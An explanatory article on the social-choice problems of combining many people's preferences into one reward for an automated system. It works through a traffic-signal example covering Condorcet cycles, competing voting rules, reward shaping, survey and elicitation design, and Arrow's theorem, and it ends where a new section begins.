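# Combining many citizens' preferences into one objective for an automated system: the social-choice problems and how they are handled

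## From many people's preferences to one reward

Social choice theory is the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one collective ranking or decision. Elections are the most familiar example, but the same problem arises whenever an automated system acts on behalf of a population, such as software that ranks patients for a donated organ or answers questions from millions of users. Such a system works by maximising a single number, but the people it affects do not all want the same thing. Any procedure for turning their views into that number, whether a vote, an average or a statistical model of their answers, is a rule for collective choice and has the strengths and weaknesses of such rules.

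The subject goes back to eighteenth-century France. In a 1785 essay, Nicolas de Condorcet advocated comparing options two at a time and letting the majority decide each pair, though he saw that the majorities can contradict one another. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda defended a system of points instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces versions of both ideas to the Middle Ages. It credits much of the subject's modern growth to the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of plausible conditions.

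Developers of machine-learning systems now face the old problem of combining people's preferences, often without calling it social choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, they fit a score to people's comparisons of outputs and then train the model to earn a high score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the usual methods treat a disagreement between two judges as noise around a shared right answer. If the judges actually want different things, fitting the score combines their preferences and sets trade-offs among them that nobody openly chose.

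### The terms, and a set of traffic lights

Suppose a city wants software to run the signals along a busy road. It can choose from three signal programmes: fast traffic, bus priority or quiet streets. Drivers make up 40% of the people affected, bus riders 35% and residents of the street 25%. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that everyone within a group agrees, which would not be true in a real city. The numbers in the table are utilities, which measure how good each programme is for a person in each group.

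| Group | Share | Fast traffic | Bus priority | Quiet streets | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 40% | 10 | 5 | 0 | fast, bus, quiet |
| Bus riders | 35% | 0 | 10 | 4 | bus, quiet, fast |
| Residents | 25% | 12 | 0 | 30 | quiet, fast, bus |

Utilities are ordinal if only their order matters, in which case the last column contains all the information they carry. They are cardinal if the size of the gaps matters too, so that it is meaningful to say residents gain 18 points and drivers lose 10 when the city moves from fast traffic to quiet streets.

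A profile is the full list of everyone's preferences over the options. The table is strictly an anonymous profile, the term that *Complexities of Majority Voting*, a teaching module, uses for a profile that gives the number of people who hold each order, without their names. An aggregation rule is any procedure that takes a profile and returns a collective ranking, score or choice. Even with three voters and two options, there are eight possible profiles. If ties are allowed, each profile has three possible decisions, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 different rules. Most are absurd, but with so many possible rules, "just add up what people want" does not specify a procedure.

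In engineering terms, the reward is the single number that the software is designed to maximise, summed over time. The policy is the software's rule for acting in each situation, and it may alternate between programmes or pick one at random. But if each programme earns a fixed reward per hour, alternating earns only an average of those rewards, which cannot exceed the best of them. The software will therefore run the top-scoring programme all the time, even if its lead over the second is small, whereas a council that voted 51 to 49 might look for a compromise.

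### Majorities that run in a circle

Simple majority is a very good rule for choosing between two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of preferences, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively whenever a voter changes sides. One could try to extend it to three programmes by building the reward from majority votes on each pair.

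Drivers and residents, who make up 65% of voters, prefer fast traffic to bus priority. Drivers and bus riders, 75% of voters, prefer bus priority to quiet streets. Bus riders and residents, 60% of voters, prefer quiet streets to fast traffic. Each option therefore loses to one of the others in a majority vote, a result called a Condorcet cycle. Every person ranks the three options consistently, and the cycle appears only when the city combines their rankings.

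A reward gives each programme a number, so it cannot follow all three majorities. Fast would need a higher number than bus, bus a higher number than quiet, and quiet a higher number than fast, which would make the number for fast greater than itself. Whatever numbers the city chooses, it must overrule at least one majority, and even the smallest is 60% of the population.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, leaving exact ties aside, a reward can match every majority preference if and only if the profile contains no Condorcet cycle. To match, the reward only has to score one option above another, by any margin, whenever more than half of the people prefer it. Without a cycle, the majority votes rank the options from best to worst, and any scores that decrease down the ranking meet this requirement.

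Three options can be ranked in six orders. When Liu and colleagues drew the population shares of those orders at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. As the number of options grows, the probability of at least one cycle among them approaches certainty exponentially fast. This second result assumes that people draw their rankings independently from a random model, with all rankings equally likely in one version and some options having a limited advantage in another. Real populations have far more structure; neighbours on a noisy street, for example, tend to agree about noise. The result is probably a poor guide to a choice among three signal programmes, but it is more worrying for a language model, whose options are all the answers it might give.

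### Three defensible rules and three winners

Some majority has to lose, so the city needs a rule for deciding which one. Three reasonable rules each lead to a different programme.

The Borda count gives an option two points for each person who ranks it first, one for each who ranks it second and none for third place. Per 100 people, bus priority gets 40 points from drivers and 70 from bus riders, for a total of 110. Fast traffic gets 80 from drivers and 25 from residents, for a total of 105, and quiet streets gets 85. Equivalently, a randomly chosen person prefers bus priority to a randomly chosen rival 55% of the time, compared with 52.5% for fast traffic and 42.5% for quiet streets. The Borda count rewards broad acceptance, and three quarters of the city rank bus priority first or second.

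Kemeny's rule, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, scores whole orders instead of single options. For each possible order, it counts the people who agree with each of the three pairwise preferences the order contains and adds up the counts. The order fast, bus, quiet contains "fast over bus" (65 people in 100), "bus over quiet" (75) and "fast over quiet" (40), for a total of 180. The order bus, quiet, fast comes second with 170, and none of the other four scores above 150, so fast traffic wins. Defenders of the rule argue that it stays as close as possible to the pairwise majorities. Here it overrides only the weakest of the three, the 60 people who prefer quiet to fast.

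The last candidate uses the cardinal numbers. Weight each group's utility by its share of the population and add up:

- Fast traffic: 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 12 = 7.0
- Bus priority: 0.40 × 5 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 5.5
- Quiet streets: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 30 = 8.9

Quiet streets wins, and bus priority, the Borda winner, comes last. The residents are the smallest group but have by far the most at stake, and there is a good argument for taking that into account. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when people have unequal stakes in a choice between two options, simple majority no longer maximizes total utility, but weighting votes in proportion to stakes does. The argument rests on the large assumption that a resident's 30 and a driver's 10 are on the same scale.

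| Rule | Collective order | Majorities it overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | bus, fast, quiet | 65% for fast over bus, 60% for quiet over fast |
| Kemeny's rule | fast, bus, quiet | 60% for quiet over fast |
| Population-weighted sum of utilities | quiet, fast, bus | 75% for bus over quiet |

The disagreement between methods does not depend on mixing rankings with utilities. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a profile of 23 voters and three options in which three methods that use only rankings produce three different winners. The methods are the Borda count; instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes; and ranked pairs, which in a cycle of three drops the majority with the smallest margin. On the traffic profile, instant runoff, ranked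 pairs and Kemeny's rule all happen to pick fast traffic, but their agreement is no reason to prefer it.

The Borda result is not very robust either. Bus priority outscores fast traffic only while bus riders are more than a third of the population, and they are 35%. If a survey undercounted them by two percentage points, the software would switch the whole road to fast traffic, because it implements only the top-ranked option. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, describes the choice of method as "itself a value judgment". In the traffic example, the preference profile stays fixed and the choice of rule decides which group gets its programme.

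### Reward shaping in the strict sense

Engineers often call adjusting a reward "reward shaping". The term has a strict and a loose meaning, and confusing them can make a political decision look like a technical one.

In the strict sense, shaping means adding hints to the reward to help a system learn. Designers do this because many tasks give rewards rarely, and a system may have to try thousands of actions before it first reaches a goal and learns that it did anything right. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes a system that trains on R + F, where R is the original reward and F is the added hint, but its designers still judge it on R alone.

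Extra rewards meant to guide a system towards a goal can teach it the wrong behaviour if they are chosen carelessly. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal, and rewarded it for driving towards the goal without penalising it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the failure with numbers. Each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses only 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. If it repeats this indefinitely, its total eventually exceeds what it could earn by reaching the goal.

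The cure is to charge for the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that hints are safe when they take the form

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. The potential, Φ, is any fixed function that assigns a number to each state, as a map might assign a height to each point. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward worth slightly less for each step it is delayed. In the bicycle example, where nothing is discounted, a step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses an extra 3, so a round trip earns the same total as it would without the hints.

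The traffic signals show how this works over time. Let Φ be minus the number of waiting cars, take γ = 0.9, and start with 20 cars in the queue. One policy cuts the queue to 10 and then to 0. Its first hint is 0.9 × (−10) + 20 = 11. Its second is 0 + 10 = 10, which is worth 9 after discounting, so the hints total 20. A slower policy leaves the queue at 20 for one step and then clears it. Its hints are 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2 and 0 + 20 = 20, and the second is worth 18 after discounting, so they also total 20.

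When the hints are added up along any path, each potential between the two ends is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials at the ends remain. Over a long run, discounting shrinks the far end to nothing (provided Φ is bounded), leaving −Φ(starting state). Every policy that starts in the same state therefore gets the same total bonus, and whichever policy was best before is still best. For tasks that end, the usual safeguard is to set Φ to zero at every final state. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of added term can make a worse policy score best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

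### Why a term for the community is something else

Suppose the city's software maximises the drivers' utilities, people complain, and an engineer adds a term for the residents with a weight w. Fast traffic then scores 10 + 12w, bus priority 5, and quiet streets 30w. As long as w is below 10/18, or about 0.56, the software still chooses fast traffic and the residents' term has no effect on the street. Above that, it runs quiet streets all day, and no weight produces a compromise between the two.

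The residents' term is not potential-based, because it depends on which programme is running and adds reward at every step while that programme runs. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 per step for quiet streets adds up to 10 for a policy that always runs quiet streets and 0 for one that never does, and nothing cancels this difference. Adding the term is reward shaping only in the loose sense of choosing the reward's terms and weights, which can change the best policy.

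Residents' preferences should be able to change which policy is best. If the city put them into potential-based form, they never could. In *IncentRL*, Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) say that whether to preserve the original policy depends on whether the preferences are meant as guidance or as a further requirement of the task. Their method subtracts from the reward a weighted penalty for outcomes far from a preferred pattern. The designer chooses those preferences rather than taking them from a survey, but the same mathematics applies to residents' preferences. In their smallest example, one action earns a reward of 1 and has a penalty of about 1.39 before weighting, while the other has no reward and no penalty. The best action switches from the first to the second when the weight passes 0.72.

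Wu and colleagues also work out how very small and very large weights on the preferences affect the best policy. If one action is strictly best in every situation, a sufficiently small weight leaves the best policy unchanged. If two policies tie under the original reward, any positive weight can decide between them. As the weight grows without limit, the preferences determine the best policy and the original reward only breaks ties. They also caution that the effect of a weight depends on the units of the original reward, so a weight of 1 does not mean an even balance. If an official announces that community input "has a weight of 0.5", the public also needs to know the scale of the rewards to judge how much influence that input has.

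A more basic problem with the strict sense is that it assumes an original reward R that is already correct, against which one can check whether the hints did any harm. Bahrpeyma makes a related point about RLHF, where the learned reward replaces the task reward instead of joining it, so preserving the original optimum is not a defined property unless someone constructs a link between the two. A city that is still working out what its signals are for is in much the same position, because it has no correct R to check against.

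### The weighted sum of criteria

What public bodies usually write down in the end is a weighted sum of criteria. The system measures several things that matter, such as travel time, bus delay and noise, converts each into a score, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

reward = w₁ × (score on criterion 1) + w₂ × (score on criterion 2) + …

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses the general term scalarisation function for any formula that collapses several objectives into one number, and gives the example of a public transport system that tries to keep down both travel times and pollution costs. The weighted sum is the simplest such formula. Its great practical attraction, which *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) spells out, is that each choice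 of weights yields an ordinary problem with a single reward, and standard learning algorithms can solve it.

Weighting criteria instead of people is less neutral than it looks, because people care about different criteria. A weight on noise is largely a weight on the people who live with it. The traffic example shows the effect if each group's utilities are treated as the scores on one criterion. Weights equal to the population shares give quiet streets, as before. Weights of 0.7 for drivers, 0.2 for bus riders and 0.1 for residents give fast traffic, which scores 8.2, against 5.5 for bus priority and 3.8 for quiet streets. Weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 give bus priority, which scores 7.5, against 5.4 for quiet streets and 4.2 for fast traffic. Each programme is therefore optimal under some set of weights that a reasonable official could publicly defend.

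A weighted sum has a limitation whatever its weights, because it applies one fixed rate of exchange between criteria everywhere. If a point of noise is worth two minutes of travel time, it is worth two minutes on both a silent street and a deafening one. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a linear sum may for this kind of reason fail to capture the behaviour people intended. It adds that researchers often use non-linear formulas instead, which represent people's wishes more accurately but complicate the algorithms.

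## Deciding whom to ask and what to ask them

In the traffic example, each group's share of the population and the strength of its preferences were given. A real city has to learn both by deciding whose views count, finding some of those people and asking them questions. Each of these steps can change which option wins, even before anyone chooses an aggregation rule.

### Whose views count

Conitzer and colleagues start from the stakeholder population, meaning everyone the system will affect. For a road, that includes people who never travel on it. If the city consults only the road's users and leaves out the residents, drivers make up 53% of those consulted and bus riders 47%. The population-weighted sum of utilities then favours bus priority, with 7.3 points against 5.3 for fast traffic and 1.9 for quiet streets. With the residents included, the same formula put quiet streets first and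 bus priority last. Some stakeholders, such as small children and animals, cannot answer a survey, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that other people may need to represent them.

Giving experts extra weight is more contentious. Most voting rules are anonymous, meaning that two voters could swap ballots without changing the result, and giving anyone extra weight breaks this. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether this democratic norm should apply to AI, where some judges have more experience than others. For the signals, it seems sensible to ask experts and residents different questions instead of giving their votes different weights. A traffic engineer knows better than a resident how much noise a programme will remove, but has no special knowledge of what an hour of quiet is worth to a resident trying to sleep.

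Even after the city decides whose preferences count, it cannot ask everyone. It could draw a random sample, convene a citizens' assembly (a panel chosen to resemble the population) or let people elect representatives. It could also let people delegate their say to someone they trust, who may delegate it further. Developers of language models have mostly hired evaluators through online work platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork.

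### Correcting a lopsided sample

Suppose the city puts a survey online and 100 people volunteer: 60 drivers, 30 bus riders and 10 residents. The Borda count gives fast traffic 130 points, bus priority 120 and quiet streets 50, so fast traffic wins.

The city would usually correct for this by reweighting the answers, multiplying each one by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. A driver's answer gets a weight of 40/60 (about 0.67), a bus rider's 35/30 (about 1.17), and a resident's 25/10 (2.5). The totals become 105 for fast traffic, 110 for bus priority and 85 for quiet streets, so bus priority wins, as it would if everyone had voted.

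The correction makes the result depend heavily on ten residents, each of whom now counts almost four times as much as a driver. If two of them ranked fast traffic first instead of second, fast traffic would tie with bus priority. By a standard approximation, 100 answers with these weights are about as informative as 77 unweighted ones. The city also needs to know each group's true share, and it may have no reliable count of who rides the bus on one particular road.

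Reweighting also corrects only for the traits the city uses to set the weights. The residents who volunteer may well be the ones most bothered by noise. Suppose quiet streets are worth 30 to them but only 20 to the average resident. With the true average, the population-weighted sum for quiet streets is 6.4 instead of 8.9, and fast traffic wins with 7.0. Adjusting the group shares would not reveal the mistake, because the shares would already be right.

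A random sample avoids this problem if the people chosen answer. Chance can still change the result when the decision is close. In a random sample of 1,000 people, bus riders would make up less than a third of the sample about one time in seven, and fast traffic would then win the Borda count. A stratified sample, which takes a fixed number of people from each group, removes that risk.

Conitzer and colleagues propose something similar for language models. Developers would train a model to predict how a judge with given characteristics would rate a response, then combine its predictions for a simulated group with the population's mix of characteristics. This provides ratings for responses that some groups never saw, but the predictions are likely to be least reliable for the groups with the fewest judges.

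### Own interest or the public good

The same person may give different answers to "Which programme would be best for you?" and "Which programme would be best for the city?" If some people answer the first question and others the second, the total is misleading. Suppose the drivers, thinking of the whole city, report the population averages from the previous section, while everyone else reports their own interest. When the city adds up the answers, the lead of quiet streets over fast traffic grows from 1.9 points to about 6.7, because the drivers' answers already include the residents' interests and the city counts those interests again.

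The wording of a question also affects what disagreement means. When people disagree about a matter of fact, such as which programme will cause fewer accidents, some of them are mistaken, and pooling many answers can cancel out errors. When they report their own interests, they may disagree without anyone being mistaken. RLHF often falls between these two cases, because a criterion such as helpfulness sounds factual, but judges may want different kinds of help.

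### What each kind of question reveals

Conitzer and colleagues want questions to be natural to answer, informative about people's values and usable in training. Free-text answers are natural and informative, but they were hard to use in training with the methods available when the paper was written in 2024. They suggest that a language model could turn written comments into a partial ranking, and that people might choose how they answer.

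| Question | A driver's answer | What the city learns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Fast over bus | The order of two options | Ten options make 45 pairs |
| Best of three | Fast | The favourite among three | More to read for each answer |
| Full ranking | Fast, bus, quiet | The whole order, but not the gaps | Tiring for long lists |
| Rating | 10, 5, 0 | The order and the size of the gaps | People use scales differently |
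| Weights on criteria | Travel time 70%, noise 10%, bus delay 20% | Trade-offs that extend to new options | Abstract, and sensitive to units |

Language-model developers rely mainly on pairwise comparisons and tend to discard the record of who gave which answer. As a result, the method extracts only about one bit per voter, according to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026). The missing information matters most when some people care much more than others.

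### Why one comparison does not show intensity

Developers commonly interpret comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats a person's choice as partly random. The chance of choosing X over Y is given by the logistic function, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is how much more utility the person gets from X. An indifferent person chooses X half the time, and a person who gets 1 more unit of utility from X than from Y chooses X 73% of the time.

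Suppose a third of the population favours X by 5 units and two thirds oppose it by 1.08. The supporters choose X 99.3% of the time and the opponents 25.4% of the time, so the overall share for X is

(0.993 + 2 × 0.254) / 3 ≈ 0.50.

A population in which everyone is indifferent would also split 50/50. But the average gain from X in the divided population is (5 − 2 × 1.08)/3, or about 0.95 units. Reversing everyone's preference gives another 50/50 split, with an average loss of about 0.95 units. If each person answers once and anonymously, a million more answers would not help the city tell these three populations apart.

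The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. Strengthening a preference for X from 1 unit to 2 raises the chance of choosing X from 73% to 88%, but strengthening it from 5 to 6 raises the chance only from 99.3% to 99.8%. The totals therefore barely reflect how strong a strong preference is. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same problem arises for any curve that is not a straight line, even with only two options. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise proves that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences of this kind.

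Ge and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, proving that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. In their model, each option is a list of numerical features, and a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. The questioner can ask about any trade-off among the features. If one person answered every possible question, averaging the answers would give the relative weights that person puts on the features. The same calculation works when each question goes to a different person.

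But the proof relies on the assumption that everyone's list of weights has the same overall length, so that nobody cares more in total than anyone else. This assumption supplies the information about intensity that the answers lack. It may be reasonable for judging chatbot replies, but it doesn't suit the road example, where the residents' utilities span 30 points and the drivers' only 10.

### Two answers from each person, or a choice of three

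Even under that assumption, one comparison per person does not show how unequally an option's benefits fall. For example, suppose two towns have two roads each. In the first, half the people want fast traffic on both roads and half want quiet on both. In the second, all four combinations of wishes are equally common. Any single question about the roads splits both towns 50/50. But if both roads become fast, everyone in the first town gets either everything they wanted or nothing, while half the people in the second get one of their two wishes.

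Asking each person about both roads tells the towns apart, because the two answers always match in the first town and match only half the time in the second. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes in their model. Asking each person a single graded question, whether they prefer one option by more than a set amount, also works for almost any amount. With the full distribution, the city could choose the option with the best average after a penalty for inequality.

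Another approach still asks each person one question but offers three options. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, begin with a population in which half the people have exactly opposite tastes to the other half, so every pairwise comparison splits 50/50, whatever those tastes are. If the city instead offers a fast, a medium and a quiet programme, and each step towards a person's preferred end is worth 5 units, the medium programme gets fewer than 1% of the choices because nearly everyone chooses fast or quiet. If everyone were indifferent, it would get a third.

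Using an earlier theorem from econometrics, Chidambaram and colleagues show that best-of-three answers can identify the whole distribution of tastes. The conditions are fairly demanding:

- Utility is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the logistic model.
- The options vary enough in every feature.
- The options a person sees do not depend on that person's tastes.
- Extreme tastes are not too common, in a technical sense that most familiar distributions satisfy.

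They also tested the idea with simulated users of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each user gave one answer, and the program had to discover the types and train a model for each type. For the opposed types, accuracy at predicting choices rose from 51.5% and 55.0% with pairs to 58.4% for both with triples. For the third type, it fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true types known reached 71% to 77%, so adding a third option closed only part of the gap.

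Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar result for a different model, in which utilities follow a joint normal distribution and liking one option can be correlated with liking or disliking another. Infinitely many such distributions fit any set of pairwise results. Asking people to choose the best of three options identifies a single distribution, apart from the arbitrary zero point and scale of the utilities. The number of answers needed grows at least with the square of the number of options, which is a serious obstacle for a long list, though not for three signal programmes.

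On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, the model trained on triples predicted choices only modestly better than the ordinary logistic model. On one set of Netflix ratings, both were right 61% of the time. Correlations between tastes mattered more when the task was to choose a sushi menu of two items. The logistic model picked two kinds of tuna, which appeal to much the same people. The model trained on triples picked tuna and sea urchin, a divisive item that some of the people less keen on tuna love. A city that can run different programmes on different streets faces a similar choice, and would want to know which tastes go together.

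### Using the time people take

People usually decide faster when they care more, so response times give some of the information about intensity that choices alone omit. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of decisions. The model assumes that a person's evidence fluctuates randomly but drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in utility between the two options. The person answers when the evidence reaches a fixed threshold on either side. Without response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

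In the example with the 50/50 split, this model predicts that the strong supporters of X take on average about 40% as long to answer as an indifferent person, and the mild opponents about 91% as long. The two populations thus give the same votes at different speeds. Echenique and colleagues count each answer as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight calculated from the response time, and average the results. They prove that this average approaches the true average preference as the number of people grows, even if each person answers only once and anonymously. On simulated data and a set of real choices between earlier and later rewards, the method did as well as one given the threshold in advance. The method that used only choices stopped improving even with more data.

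The main weakness is the assumption that everyone has the same threshold, which would make a cautious person with strong views look almost indifferent. Reading time is another difficulty, since people may spend a minute reading two long chatbot answers before they start to decide. The model can include this delay, but someone has to estimate it. Standard datasets for language models do not yet include response times, though recording them would take almost no extra work.

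### Whether people give the same answer twice

All these methods assume that people have settled preferences to recover. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler et al., 2024) tested this by asking participants the same questions, about which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers around 10% to 18% of the time, and more often on questions they found difficult or took longer to answer.

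The Bradley–Terry model would predict some of this. Under the model, a person with a preference of 1.08 units chooses against it about a quarter of the time, even if their values stay the same. These random slips partly cancel in a large sample, so they matter more in a model of one person's values. A mood or news story that shifts everyone in the same direction does not cancel.

Later work suggests that noise is only part of the explanation. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) found that some people interviewed about kidney allocation changed their opinions or lacked confidence in their decisions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) questions whether software that chooses what to ask based on earlier answers is reliable when people are indecisive. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that a forced choice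 can hide answers that are neither yes nor no, so apparent disagreement may partly reflect people who had no firm preference. An explicit "no preference" option would help to distinguish these people from those who actually disagree.

A city could repeat a few questions and give less weight to answers that change, but this favors people who answer consistently. Residents who hesitate between undisturbed sleep and a quicker ambulance may be thinking harder than drivers who answer at once. Conitzer and colleagues also warn that a power to correct people's stated views could be used to remove inconvenient ones.

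### Two datasets built to show disagreement

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a large collection of feedback on language models, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples designed to match the census in Britain and the United States. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. Because the ratings remain linked to each person's profile, other researchers can reweight them or compare groups. The ranking of the models depended partly on whose ratings the researchers used.

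Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, note a growing number of calls to collect preferences by person or group instead of pooling them anonymously. This makes disagreement visible, but someone still has to decide how to combine the answers.

The Community Alignment dataset addresses a different problem, which is that people cannot express a preference for an answer nobody shows them. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 leading language models. Comparing several replies from such models would therefore reveal little about how people differ. The researchers instead prompted a model to produce contrasting replies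 and collected almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. The traffic survey has the same weakness if every programme on the form is a variety of fast traffic, because the residents' answers will not show that they wanted quiet.

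## What no rule for combining rankings can deliver

Even if the city has asked the right people and each of them has honestly given a full ranking, it still has to combine the rankings. In the traffic example, both the Borda count and Kemeny's rule overruled a majority. Arrow studied such rules in general. He listed properties that any acceptable rule should have and showed that, with three or more options, no rule has them all.

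### Arrow's five conditions

Number the people 1 to n. Write x Rᵢ y when person i likes x at least as much as y, and x Pᵢ y when person i strictly prefers x. A rule f turns the profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) into a collective relation R, whose strict part is P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions in what is now their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever people prefer. In symbols, f(R₁, …, Rₙ) exists for every list of n orderings of the options.
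- Collective order: the result ranks all the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties. For all x, y and z, either x R y or y R x (completeness), and if x R y and y R z, then x R z (transitivity).
- Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective order puts x above y. If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the collective order of x and y depends only on how people order x and y. If Rᵢ and R′ᵢ agree on x and y for every i, then R and R′ agree on x and y.
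- Non-dictatorship: nobody always gets their way. There is no person d such that, for every profile and every x and y, x P_d y implies x P y.

Arrow regarded these conditions as value judgements. Each looks modest by itself, but together they eliminate almost every rule. In *From Condorcet’s paradox to Arrow*, D’Antoni (2024) counts the rules for three people with strict rankings of three options. There are 216 possible profiles, and more than 10¹⁶⁸ rules that assign a collective ranking to every profile. Only eight ways of settling pairs satisfy both Pareto and IIA. Three of these copy one person's ranking. The other five follow any unanimous preference, but when people disagree about a pair, one sides with the majority, one sides with the minority, and three do the opposite of what a particular person wants. Each of these five produces a cycle on some profile.

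The demand for a collective order cannot be dropped when the objective is a numerical reward, because giving each programme a score already ranks them. Of any two scores, one is at least as large as the other, and if a ≥ b and b ≥ c, then a ≥ c, so the order is complete and transitive. If the software must also accept any rankings the survey returns, every formula that turns those rankings into a reward must violate Pareto, IIA or non-dictatorship. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, observes that virtually every rule in use satisfies Pareto and non-dictatorship, so the condition that fails is usually IIA.

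### How the proof gets from everyone to one person

The classic proof is about which groups have power over the result. A group is decisive on x over y if the collective order puts x above y whenever all the group's members prefer x, whatever everyone else wants. The Pareto condition makes the whole population decisive on every pair. A dictator is one person who is decisive on every pair.

The first step shows that a group that can decide one pair of options can decide every pair. Suppose the collective order puts fast traffic above bus priority when everyone in some group G prefers fast and everyone outside G prefers bus. Now suppose G's members rank fast first, bus second and quiet third, while everyone else puts bus first and ranks the other two in any order.

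- G gets fast above bus, by assumption.
- Everyone prefers bus to quiet, so bus comes above quiet, by Pareto.
- Fast therefore comes above quiet, by transitivity.

By IIA, the order of fast and quiet cannot depend on where people put bus, so G is decisive on fast over quiet. A similar argument, in which G's members rank quiet above fast and fast above bus while everyone else puts fast last, shows that G is decisive on quiet over bus. Repeating these two arguments shows that G is decisive on every pair.

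The second step shrinks the group. Take any decisive group with at least two members and divide it in two. Give one part the drivers' ranking (fast, bus, quiet) and the other the residents' ranking (quiet, fast, bus). Give everyone outside the group the bus riders' ranking (bus, quiet, fast). The whole group prefers fast to bus, so the collective order puts fast above bus. What it does with fast and quiet leaves two possibilities:

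- If fast comes above quiet, the people with the drivers' ranking have won alone, because everyone else prefers quiet. By the spreading argument, they are decisive on every pair.
- If quiet comes level with fast or above it, quiet also comes above bus. Only the people with the residents' ranking want that, so they are decisive on every pair.

Either way, the decisive group contains a smaller decisive group. If we start with the whole population and keep dividing, we eventually reach a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

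The rankings in this second step are the ones from the traffic example, and they form a Condorcet cycle, the same pattern that makes majority rule fail. D'Antoni's version of the proof makes this connection explicit. It gives a procedure that takes any non-dictatorial rule meeting Pareto and IIA and finds a profile on which the rule produces a cycle.

### What happens when an option disappears

On the traffic profile, the Borda count puts bus priority above fast traffic, by 110 points to 105. Suppose the council then removes the quiet-streets programme from the list because it cannot afford it. With two options left, the Borda count is a simple majority vote. Fast traffic now beats bus priority by 65 to 35, even though nobody has changed their mind about either programme.

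IIA compares two profiles over the same list of options, so Maskin treats an option that drops out as one that everybody ranks last. If all three groups move quiet streets to the bottom and keep the other two in order, fast traffic gets 165 points and bus priority 135. The order of fast traffic and bus priority still reverses, so the Borda count violates IIA. Kemeny's rule fails on a different pair. It puts fast above quiet on the original profile, but if everyone moved bus priority to the bottom, it would put quiet above fast.

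It is debatable how serious a fault this is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds surprisingly little in the literature to justify IIA. Arrow illustrated the condition with a candidate who dies after the vote, but a death changes who is available, while IIA concerns changes in what voters prefer. Gerry Mackie objects that "irrelevant" options can be quite relevant. Ralph Nader was on the ballot in the 2000 American presidential election, so it is not obvious that voters' opinions of him should be ignored when comparing George W. Bush and Al Gore.

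For an automated system, the practical worry is that whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result. An official who favours buses could add a quiet-streets programme that the city will never pay for, and under the Borda count this addition would be enough to put bus priority ahead of fast traffic.

### When opinions lie along a line

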